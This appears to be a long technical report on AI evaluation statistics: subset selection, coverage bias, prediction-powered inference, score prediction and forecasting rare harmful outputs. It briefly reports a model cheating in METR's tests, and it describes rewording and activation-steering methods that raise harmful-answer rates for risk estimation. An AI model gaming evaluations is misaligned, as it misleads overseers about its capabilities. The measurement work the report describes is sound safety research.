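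Models from a new developer caused much less of a problem than stronger models did. When Bowyer and colleagues left out a whole family of models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and tested on that family, the typical error hardly changed, at 1.92 points. Stronger models cause trouble because they can pass questions that every old model failed. Those questions don't help explain differences between the old models' scores, so the method has no basis for selecting them or for estimating how passing them affects the full score. When a new model passes them, its full score rises, but the subset doesn't reflect the increase.

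The correction in the last row comes from Zhang and colleagues' *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). It starts from a random sample of questions, which the new model answers. From those answers, the software learns how the new model's results relate to the old models' results, and uses this to predict how it would do on every question. The corrected score is

score on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample)

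where n is the size of the sample and N the size of the benchmark. Suppose a model gets 60% on 100 questions out of 1,000. The software predicts 55% for the sample and 50% for the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly too easy. The corrected score is 60 + 0.9 × (50 − 55) = 55.5%. If the predictions are poor, the correction adds little, but the random sample still keeps the estimate from drifting far off. On models similar to the old ones, it was less accurate than Bowyer and colleagues' own method, so a team would have to decide which situation it is in before it sees the results.

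### Tasks that no model has solved

The middle-difficulty filter makes the same problem worse for anyone looking for emerging capabilities. Tasks that depend on such a capability have past pass rates at or near zero, so the filter removes the tasks where the capability would first appear. This is an inference from how the filter works, not a result of Ndzomga's tests, which measured how well the filter ranks agents.

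For example, suppose a suite has 100 tasks. Most models solve 30 of them, 40 are of middling difficulty, and no model has solved the other 30. The best old model solves all 30 easy tasks and 36 of the middling ones, for a score of 66%. A new model solves the 30 easy tasks, 38 of the middling ones and 15 that were previously unsolved, for a score of 83%. On the middling tasks alone, the scores are 90% and 95%. An evaluator who used the filter to keep only the middling tasks would see a gain of two tasks, which could be luck, and would miss the 15 newly solved ones.

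Ndzomga advises running the full benchmark after a large jump in capability, and treats a sudden rise in pass rates on the chosen tasks as a warning sign. This would work if a new capability also helped with tasks of middling difficulty. In the example, the pass rate on those tasks rises by only five points, which might not prompt a full run. Ndzomga also tracked agents on Terminal-Bench over three and a half months, and the rankings held up well. But those rankings covered a whole leaderboard, where one unusual agent has little influence.

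A remedy is to use part of the rollout budget on unsolved tasks or on tasks drawn at random. Suppose the team can run 50 rollouts on the suite of 100 tasks, and the new model has a narrow ability that lets it solve three of the 30 unsolved tasks. The table gives the chance that the team sees at least one of these successes if it runs each unsolved task at most once. In one column the model always solves the three tasks, and in the other it succeeds one time in five.

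| How the team spends 50 rollouts | Model always succeeds | Model succeeds one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 on middling tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 40 on middling tasks, 10 on random unsolved tasks | 72% | 19% |
| 50 tasks drawn at random from the whole suite | 88% | 27% |
| 20 on middling tasks, 30 on all the unsolved tasks | 100% | 49% |

Ten rollouts on unsolved tasks are worthwhile if the new ability is reliable, but they usually miss an ability that works only occasionally. Running a random half of the suite does better than reserving these ten rollouts because it includes about 15 unsolved tasks, though it may rank agents less well than the filter. For a team that mainly wants early warning, running every unsolved task once is the best of the four options, and it still leaves 20 rollouts for comparing the model with earlier ones. These results are calculated for an invented suite. Terminal-Bench's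 dated records would allow a test on real agents, by replaying the leaderboard in order and noting when each way of allocating the rollouts would have detected the first success on an unsolved task.

A team can keep the reserve from distorting the ranking by comparing agents on the middling tasks and reporting successes on unsolved tasks separately. To estimate the full score as well, it can draw tasks at random from each group and weight the results by group size. If the new model solves 5 of 10 tasks drawn at random from the 30 unsolved ones, the best estimate is that it can solve about 15 of the 30. That estimate is right on average whether or not the new model resembles the old ones, although a sample of 10 leaves a wide margin of error.

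Unsolved tasks need more care than middling ones. Some may be impossible because of a faulty instruction or a missing tool, and a team can remove these by having a person try to solve each task before running any rollouts. Others may be unsolved only because earlier evaluators stopped the attempts too soon. Giving the reserved rollouts a higher token budget would address this, but ten rollouts at five times the normal token use would consume as many tokens as the whole original test. Someone should also read the transcript of any first success, in case the model cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

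## Which tests get run, and how selective coverage biases the picture

Choosing items well inside one benchmark doesn't help if nobody runs that benchmark on the model. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Yuchen Zeng and Dimitris Papailiopoulos built a table of public scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They started from the release documents of a few well-known models, followed up every competitor those documents mentioned, and added scores from leaderboards. By May 2026 the table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) had a score. Merging near-duplicate versions of models and benchmarks hardly changed that share.

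The average model had about 24 scores, but the scores were concentrated among popular models and popular benchmarks. Among the models and benchmarks with the most data, the scores came mainly from tests of mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. Filling in the 54,915 missing scores would cost about $27 million at HAL's average of about $490 for one model on one benchmark.

### What an empty cell means

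A test may have been run even if its cell is empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that the scores in a release are a small fraction of those a developer produces while building a model. Other cells make little sense to fill, such as those pairing a text-only model with an image benchmark. The 7.6% therefore covers only public scores, and the share of combinations that someone has tested is probably much higher.

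If a developer has an unpublished score, it at least knows the result. But outsiders get a skewed picture if the developer publishes only the scores that make its model look good, which are the low ones on a test of dangerous abilities. If nobody has run the test, even the developer can't take the ability into account.

The gaps also differ between open-weight and closed models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) checked 62 AI systems for two figures that forecasters like to combine: training compute and METR's time horizon. Only seven systems had both. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had a compute figure but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon but only eight had a compute figure. Costa selected the systems by hand, so these proportions don't describe the whole field. METR did test several DeepSeek and Qwen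 models in 2025, but Costa used only results from the current version of METR's test suite, so a model that METR has tested can still lack a time horizon in this dataset.

The public results also come from few sources. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's record. A flaw in METR's tasks could affect all 52, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent tests would be.

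### Benchmarks and the risks regulators name

Counting filled cells treats every benchmark as equally important, but a regulator wants to know whether the tests address particular risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. This list is also selective. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes it as a compromise after a dispute over whether to focus on extreme risks, and notes that it almost leaves out fundamental rights.

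Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked how much of the usual testing concerns these risks. They listed 23 widely used benchmarks from the public documentation of five large developers. They picked five of these, added Humanity's Last Exam, and used a language model to sort the resulting 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists. They checked the model's sorting against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts.

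On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Grouped by risk, harmful manipulation accounted for 88.2%, CBRN for 1.7%, cyber offence for 0.8% and loss of control for 0.4%. No question dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

The 88.2% figure is less reassuring than it looks because none of the six benchmarks was designed to test whether a model can manipulate people. Most of the counted questions probably qualify because a model that invents facts could mislead someone.

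The zeros may also be misleading, because Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, as well as SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used. Counting questions is also crude, since a full attack on AISI's simulated corporate network would count as a single item. The audit is good evidence that the standard benchmarks reveal very little about three of the four risks, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for them.

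Newer public tests have filled some of the gap. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the same four risks and ran them on 18 models. They chose benchmarks that seemed to give the clearest evidence for each risk, so every risk has some tests by design. They call the coverage uneven and warn that some harms may be weakly represented or absent.

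Their basic score also measures how safely a model behaves, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon scores well even if it could have helped. Users can adjust the score for capability, but the adjustment relies on a general index of model intelligence and doesn't test the dangerous ability itself. Much of the gap therefore remains for an evaluator worried about missed capabilities.

Emmerson and colleagues also ran each item in four altered versions and one simulated work setting. Counting only the worst of the five results lowered the models' scores by 14 to 37 points compared with the average. Some of this drop is due to chance. If a model had an independent 90% chance of responding safely in each condition, its average would be 90, but all five responses would be safe only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Also, about 17% of the altered items that a human rater checked no longer tested the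 original harm. The results still give some reason to doubt a safety score based on a single wording.

Readers can easily overlook such limits. In a survey of 21 people who had tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it doesn't represent.

### Why a larger sample doesn't cure selection

Suppose a field has 10,000 possible tasks. A program can grade half of them, and a model solves 70% of those. The other half need an expert to grade them, and the model solves 40% of those, so its true success rate is 55%. If evaluators run twice as many program-graded tasks as expert-graded ones, the model will score 60% on average, however many tasks they run. Running more tasks only narrows the 95% confidence interval around that score, from about 48–72% with 60 tasks to about 56–64% with 600, which no longer includes the true rate.

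*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains how the statistician Xiao-Li Meng split this kind of error into three parts in 2018. Written as a formula,

error = ρ × σ × √((1 − f) / f)

Here f is the fraction of all possible tasks that someone tested, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across all tasks, and ρ is the correlation between being tested and the outcome.

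To derive the formula, let R be 1 for a tested task and 0 for an untested one, and let Y be the outcome. The average outcome among tested tasks is the average of R × Y over all tasks, divided by f. Subtracting the true average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. The covariance is ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because R equals 1 for a fraction f of the tasks and so has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula.

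In the example with 600 tasks, f is 6%, σ is about 50 percentage points and the error is 5 points, so ρ is only about 0.025. That correlation is enough to put the true rate outside the confidence interval, though most people would dismiss it as noise.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the problem with real ratings. They used PRISM, a dataset of 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. When users saw several responses, they also chose one to continue with. The chosen responses had an average rating of 81.7, and the rejected ones 54.1. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear, then calculated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. With 5% of the responses, the correlation between being sampled and the rating was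 0.029 in size, so the error was

0.029 × √(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 0.13 standard deviations

A 5% sample of PRISM has about 3,400 ratings, but its typical error is the same as that of a truly random sample of about 63 ratings.

The bias persisted when Kawano and colleagues took larger samples. The square root in the formula shrinks as f grows, but the correlation grew because rejected responses were still about twice as likely to appear. When f is 20%, the correlation would have to be about 0.06 to produce the same error. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

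The strength of selection used here is typical of online surveys with volunteers. For AI benchmarks, the correlation could be larger or smaller.

Statisticians disagree about how widely the formula applies. Much of the debate concerns a large Covid-19 survey on Facebook, which estimated US vaccination rates less accurately than a small random survey did. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, reply that the formula applies only to estimating a population average and ignores measurement errors. Both objections matter for AI tests. An evaluator looking for a missed capability cares more about individual abilities than about an average, and a scoring bug can distort results even from a perfectly random sample.

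A skewed set of tests may still be useful for comparisons, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* suggests for surveys. If the skew raises the scores of a new model and its predecessor equally, the difference between their scores is still accurate. The comparison fails if the new model has improved mainly on the kinds of task the set omits.

### Repairing a skewed sample

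To correct the bias from selective coverage, evaluators have to start before the tests run, by listing all the tasks and giving each one a known, nonzero chance of selection. The chances can differ between tasks. Kawano and colleagues recommend this method, called probability sampling, for AI evaluation in general.

The evaluators then weight each result by 1 divided by the task's chance of selection. Suppose the 600 tasks in the example were a random 400 of the 5,000 that a program can grade (8%) and a random 200 of the 5,000 that need an expert (4%). The weights are 12.5 and 25. If the model solved 280 of the 400 and 80 of the 200, the estimate is

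(280 × 12.5 + 80 × 25) / 10,000 = 55%

The same results gave 60% without the weights. If the evaluators didn't know the chances of selection, they would have to guess the weights, and they couldn't tell from the results alone whether they had guessed right.

Expert grading is often too expensive for a large sample, but cheap automated scores can make a small one go further. Suppose a model has written 1,000 long answers:

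1. A second language model, acting as judge, marks all 1,000 and passes 62%.
2. Experts mark a random 100 of them and pass 55. The judge had passed 60 of the same 100.
3. The judge was 5 points too generous on the random set, so the evaluators subtract 5 points from 62%. The estimate is 57%.

A constant bias in the judge cancels out because it affects the first step and the correction equally. Precision depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If they disagree on 15 of the 100 answers, the standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 5.0 for the experts' marks alone. Without the judge, the experts would have to mark about 168 answers to reach the same precision.

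Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The correction in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* works the same way but uses predictions based on older models instead of a judge.

A poor proxy score can make the estimate worse. Kawano and colleagues compared several versions of the method on 9,324 questions of 34 types, using the known results of Microsoft's phi-4 model. They drew a random 10% of the questions and used them to estimate the model's accuracy on each type. The proxy score in one test was whether an older mathematics model had answered the question correctly, and in the other it was the share of earlier models that had.

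| Method | Typical error with the mathematics model's answers (points) | Typical error with earlier models' pass rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Full correction | 10.6 | 7.4 |
| Correction scaled to the quality of the cheap score | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Scaled correction, with information shared between related question types | 7.2 | 5.9 |

Scaling the correction gives a proxy score less influence when it is poor. Sharing information between question types helps further. Using earlier models' pass rates, this method was almost as accurate as a plain random sample twice the size, which had an error of 5.6 points. But sharing pulls uncertain estimates towards the usual pattern, so it can hide a question type on which a model is unexpectedly good.

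Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine several cheap signals and let their influence vary between parts of a benchmark. They report efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times. Their formula for the gain is

1 / (1 − (1 − π) × R²)

where π is the share of answers with an expensive label and R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the cheap signals explain. With 5% of the answers labelled, signals that explain half of the variation give a gain of 1.9, and signals that explain 90% give 6.9. Large gains therefore require cheap signals that are nearly as good as the expensive labels. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers. The gains may be smaller for dangerous skills that only specialists can judge.

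Cheap scores from a language model can't replace the random sample, because they don't correct a skewed set of user ratings. Kawano and colleagues had a language model score all 68,371 PRISM responses for about $6. It scored chosen responses only about 5 points higher than rejected ones, while the users' own ratings differed by about 28 points, so its scores captured little of the difference that had skewed the sample.

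Probability sampling also needs a list of everything that could be tested. A task that nobody has written can't be selected, and weighting the results can't correct for its absence. Evaluators need other methods to search for abilities that no benchmark covers.

### Predicting the missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their table to predict missing scores from known ones. For this they used only its better-filled part, 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Their method, BenchPress, works in four steps:

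1. It converts each percentage score s to ln(s / (100 − s)). On this scale, a rise from 90% to 93% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 60%.
2. It rescales the benchmarks so that they all have the same average and spread.
3. It fits the known scores with the equation: score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂. The two u values describe the model and the two v values describe the benchmark.
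4. It uses the equation to predict the missing scores and converts them back to percentages.

The equation has only two products because two factors seem to describe most of the differences between models. One factor tracks general ability, and all 133 benchmarks count towards it in the same direction. The other separates models that do relatively well on coding and long texts from those that do relatively well on web research and competition mathematics.

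To check this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for parts of the table without gaps. These ranged from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13 benchmarks, and two factors explained between 91% and 98% of the variation. High percentages are easier to reach in parts this small, since five factors can always describe the differences between six models exactly. The parts without gaps also contain the most widely tested models and benchmarks, so they are poor evidence about unusual ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got better evidence by hiding known scores and predicting them, which produced smaller errors with two factors than with three or more.

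BenchPress was also tested on 27 newly released models, using only data from models released earlier. Its median error was 9.2 points when it was given one of a new model's scores, 4.83 points with five scores, and 2.57 points with ten.

These medians make the predictions look somewhat better than they are, because they count the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. If a model has 30 known scores and five are revealed, the median of all 30 errors falls between the 10th and 11th smallest of the 25 actual prediction errors, when it should be the 13th. With ten revealed, it falls between the 5th and 6th smallest of 20. Part of the apparent gain from revealing five more scores therefore comes from counting five more zeros.

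The errors also vary about 40-fold between models. Predictions are worse for models with low scores, few known results or no close match among the other models, and for those that don't reason step by step before answering. They are also worse when the data contain no recent models. BenchPress does worst on benchmarks where scores vary widely, few models have results, or no other benchmark gives similar results. A new test of a dangerous ability is likely to have at least the last two problems.

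Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second predictor to estimate how reliable each prediction is. For the 20% of predictions with the highest estimated reliability, the median error was 1.8 points, compared with 4.6 for all predictions.

### Abilities that depart from the pattern

BenchPress can't detect an unusual ability if nobody runs the benchmark that measures it. One of the recommended sets of five benchmarks covers science questions, expert exams, general knowledge, competitive programming and visual puzzles. If two models get the same five scores, BenchPress predicts the same result for both on a hacking benchmark, even if one has learned to find software flaws and the other hasn't. A team that skipped the hacking benchmark because the prediction looked reliable would miss the difference.

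Zeng and Papailiopoulos claim only that some scores can be inferred from others, and stress that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data. They say that BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model whose abilities are unlike those of any other model in the table, and that future models may require a third factor. Their scores also come from public reports of tests run with different prompts, settings and software, so a prediction based on them may differ from the result of a controlled test.

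BenchPress is more useful for finding unusual abilities if the team still runs the benchmark and compares the score with the prediction. If the prediction is 12% and the model scores 45%, someone should read the transcripts. Smaller differences are harder to notice. A new ability that lets the model solve 3 more tasks in a suite of 100 raises the score by 3 points, which is less than BenchPress's usual error. The comparison will also produce false alarms. BenchPress can give a range that should contain the true score 90% of the time, so about 4 of 40 scores would fall outside their ranges even if nothing unusual had happened.

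A team that can't run every benchmark could start with those whose predicted scores are least reliable. It should also run a few of the others, chosen at random, because the reliability estimates come from past models and may be wrong for a new one. If the model beats its predictions by an average of 3 points on 20 benchmarks drawn at random from 100, the team can raise its estimate for all 100 by about 3 points. But if the model has an unexpected ability that shows up on only one of the 100, the random set has a 20% chance of including that benchmark.

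The same approach could measure the bias in the public record. Running the tests for 100 empty cells, chosen at random from those that make sense to fill, would cost about $49,000 at HAL's average price. Comparing the results with BenchPress's predictions would show whether models do better or worse than predicted on tests where their results are unpublished.

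## Forecasting rare behaviour and emerging capabilities from small measurements

A team could also get the scores that BenchPress predicts by running the benchmark. But nobody can measure before release how a model will respond to billions of user queries, or measure today what a stronger future model will be able to do. Researchers estimate both by fitting a trend to measurements they can make and extrapolating from it.

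### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

If an evaluator sends 1,000 queries once each and every answer is harmless, the results contain no trend to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A query that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries is far more dangerous than one that gets it once in a million, but a single test of either would probably produce a refusal.

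At scale, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The forecast therefore uses only those:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the second, and so on.
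4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Among n future queries, the most dangerous one should have a share of about 1/n. Solving for its score gives ψ = −(ln n + b) / a, and its probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and one of them, the Gumbel, is straight on this scale.

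Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth most dangerous has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and the most dangerous 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks in size by a quarter, from 4 to 3, between the top 1 in 100 queries and the top 1 in 1,000. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 and 1.69 at 100,000. The forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries is therefore 10^−1.69, or about 2%. Ten points determine the slope only roughly. If the exponent shrank by 18% or 32% each time instead of 25%, the forecast would be 1% or 4%.

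The chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where the product is the earlier formula for a miss with a different p for each query. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base versions (the models before training as assistants). Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

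If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably concern tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Underestimates can make a developer feel safe when it shouldn't, and the tail method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

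In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate this without sampling, but the probability excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

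Forecasts can also help a team decide which model to use when searching for a dangerous query. The team could have a strong model write the queries, or have a model that costs a tenth to a hundredth as much write many more. In 223 comparisons, the forecast identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

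### Estimating a rare answer with fewer samples

A method from April 2026 reduces the cost of finding elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from this version and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer:

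weight = probability of the answer from the real model / probability of the answer from the unsafe version

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of samples. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The weights add up to 100 / 2,000 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an elicitation probability of 0.01%. Sampling the real model 500 times would show no harmful answer 95% of the time. The weighted method, called importance sampling, works poorly if the unsafe version is too different from the real model, because a few answers with huge weights then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues limit this problem by mixing the two models or by switching to the real one partway through an answer.

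Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also show how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it asks each question only once. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked each one 10,000 times.

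Part of that increase could come from grading errors. A second model judged the answers, and if it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of the questions would get at least one false mark. The error rate can't have been that high for every model, because only 18% of the questions got a harmful mark for Olmo 3 7B. But estimating the rate of a one-in-10,000 event requires a judge with a false positive rate below one in 10,000.

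The method also requires access to the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues found no case of external evaluators using such methods on a closed model, so for now only developers could use it on most frontier models. Angell and colleagues tested it on five small open-weight models that answer in one turn without a long chain of reasoning, and they leave agents to future work.

### When users ask differently

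A tail forecast assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, so they did not test how accurate the forecast is when the kind of query also changes.

Small changes in wording can make a harmful answer far more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, reword 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. For one question, the most effective rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. If the test set contains only the original wording of such questions, the fitted line will be far too low, and adding more questions in the same style won't raise it.

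A forecast can also fail even when test and user queries come from the same distribution. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of these, in which case the ten highest scores don't reflect the trick at all. Among 100,000 user queries, about two will use it. Malicious users make this worse because they change their queries after seeing what fails.

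Angell and colleagues did forecast the worst result on unseen queries accurately, but this test was easier because they used a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the other 70%, a sample only 2.3 times as large. The split also probably put rewordings of the same question on both sides. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast from real queries after release. This would show whether users' queries have drifted from the test set, but only once the model is already in use.

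### Why steady progress can look sudden

Forecasting what a stronger model will do is harder because the weaker models may all score zero. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each succeeds independently with the same probability, and one failure ends the attempt:

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the whole task | Average steps completed | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
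| 80% | 1.2% | 4.0 | 259 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 | 24 |
| 98% | 67% | 16.3 | 3 |

The success rate per step rises by 10 points and then by 8, while the success rate on the whole task rises by 11 points and then by 55. An evaluator who ran the weakest model ten times would have an 89% chance of seeing no successes, and might later conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the reported jumps came from pass/fail scoring. They replotted the results with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and found mostly smooth curves. Schaeffer and colleagues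 allowed that some jumps might be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

Later work supports a mixed view. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that abilities appeared once a model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a tipping point, which remained even with continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, citing sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together while a small model was training. These results are a reason not to assume that abilities always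 improve smoothly, although abrupt changes within one training run don't show that abilities will jump between one frontier model and the next.

An apparent jump can also occur without pass/fail scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an average over easy and hard tasks can show a threshold that neither group shows separately. It recommends checking a claimed jump with a continuous score, within each level of difficulty and with different prompts.

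A jump caused by scoring still matters to an attacker who needs all 20 steps to succeed. But if only the pass rate jumps, evaluators may be able to predict the jump by measuring something else.

### Signals from models that still fail

Partial credit is the most direct way to do this. In the 20-step example, the average number of completed steps roughly doubles from the first model to the second, and a team can use this average to estimate the success rate per step. Suppose the failure rate per step fell from 20% to 10%, and the team expects it to halve again to 5%. The forecast for the whole task is then 0.95^20, or 36%, whereas a straight line through the first two pass rates would give 23%. AISI's counts of completed steps on its simulated networks could support similar forecasts if the steps are similar in difficulty. If step 15 needs a skill the model lacks entirely, steady progress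 on the first 14 steps is little help in predicting when the model will complete the task.

A question with a single short answer has no steps to count. Researchers can instead use the probability the model gives to a correct solution, but this can rank models poorly. Van Adrichem and colleagues used it to rank seven weak models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and seven on Humanity's Last Exam. Kendall's τ between these rankings and the true ones, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam.

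Repeating a task many times keeps the original pass/fail standard and can turn a zero into a small positive number. The last column of the table shows that a good chance of one success takes 259 attempts at 80% per step. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to reduce the number of attempts needed. It uses a total of 10,000 samples, spread over a whole set of problems, to forecast the share of problems that a model would solve at least once in up to 10,000 attempts at each. The paper argues that earlier methods did this badly because their statistical approximations break down when samples are few.

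The result also depends on how many attempts count. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked the seven models on Humanity's Last Exam by average score and by success in at least one attempt. Kendall's τ between the two rankings fell from 0.62 with five attempts to 0.05 with 50. A model that solves many questions occasionally may have a lower average score than one that solves a few reliably, so a team has to decide which of the two measures it wants to forecast.

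Another signal comes from fine-tuning weaker models on the task, as Snell and colleagues did in 2024 with a family of models and varying amounts of task data. Evaluators train each small model on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 solved examples and fit a curve relating the score to both the model and the number of examples. They then set the number of examples to zero to predict a larger model's score without fine-tuning. This requires solved examples and permission to fine-tune the models. For a dangerous task, it also means making models that are better at it.

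### Giving away part of the solution

*Hinted Scaling Laws* makes a hard task measurable by revealing part of the answer. van Adrichem and colleagues tried three kinds of hint, each with a level H that is zero for the original task:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution, without the final answer.
- Masking shows the whole solution with a random share of its words hidden.
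- Logit mixing combines the model's preferences for each next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model.

Accuracy rose smoothly with the level of the hint, even for models that scored near zero without one. A bigger hint also had much the same effect as a bigger model, which makes the forecast possible. The researchers fitted the accuracy of the smaller models at all hint levels with one equation:

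accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) / (1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

C is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute. F is the level at which weak models stay flat, and L and A are the lower and upper ends of an S-shaped curve. Entering a larger model's C and setting H to zero gives a forecast of its ordinary score.

For example, suppose revealing half of a solution helps as much as multiplying training compute by 100. A model trained with 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOP) then does as well with that hint as a 10²² FLOP model does without it. A team can test the small model with hints to estimate part of the curve that it could otherwise measure only by training the large one.

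The most detailed test used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with twelve amounts of compute, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models below 10²² FLOP scored 0.5% to 2% without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied logit mixing to models up to 10²⁰ FLOP and forecast the score of the largest model, which had 1,000 times the compute, to within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints missed by 13 points.

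They also tested truncation and masking on released Qwen and Gemma model families, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. Across families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. Much of the difference comes from cases where the ordinary curve had almost no signal to fit. Fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

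These results depend on favourable conditions. For all but the largest Delphi model, the team averaged the scores of three models trained with different random starting points. When they used one model per level of compute, the average error with logit mixing rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Frontier developers are unlikely to train each model three times. On Delphi, truncation and masking gave large errors in opposite directions when each was used alone to forecast more than ten times ahead. Logit mixing also needs a suitable teacher, and for the released families, teachers from the same family gave poor forecasts.

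The main results also leave out combinations of model family and benchmark where every model scored zero, since the ordinary curve would trivially predict zero. Those combinations matter for early warning because they would show how often hints lead to a forecast of an ability that doesn't appear.

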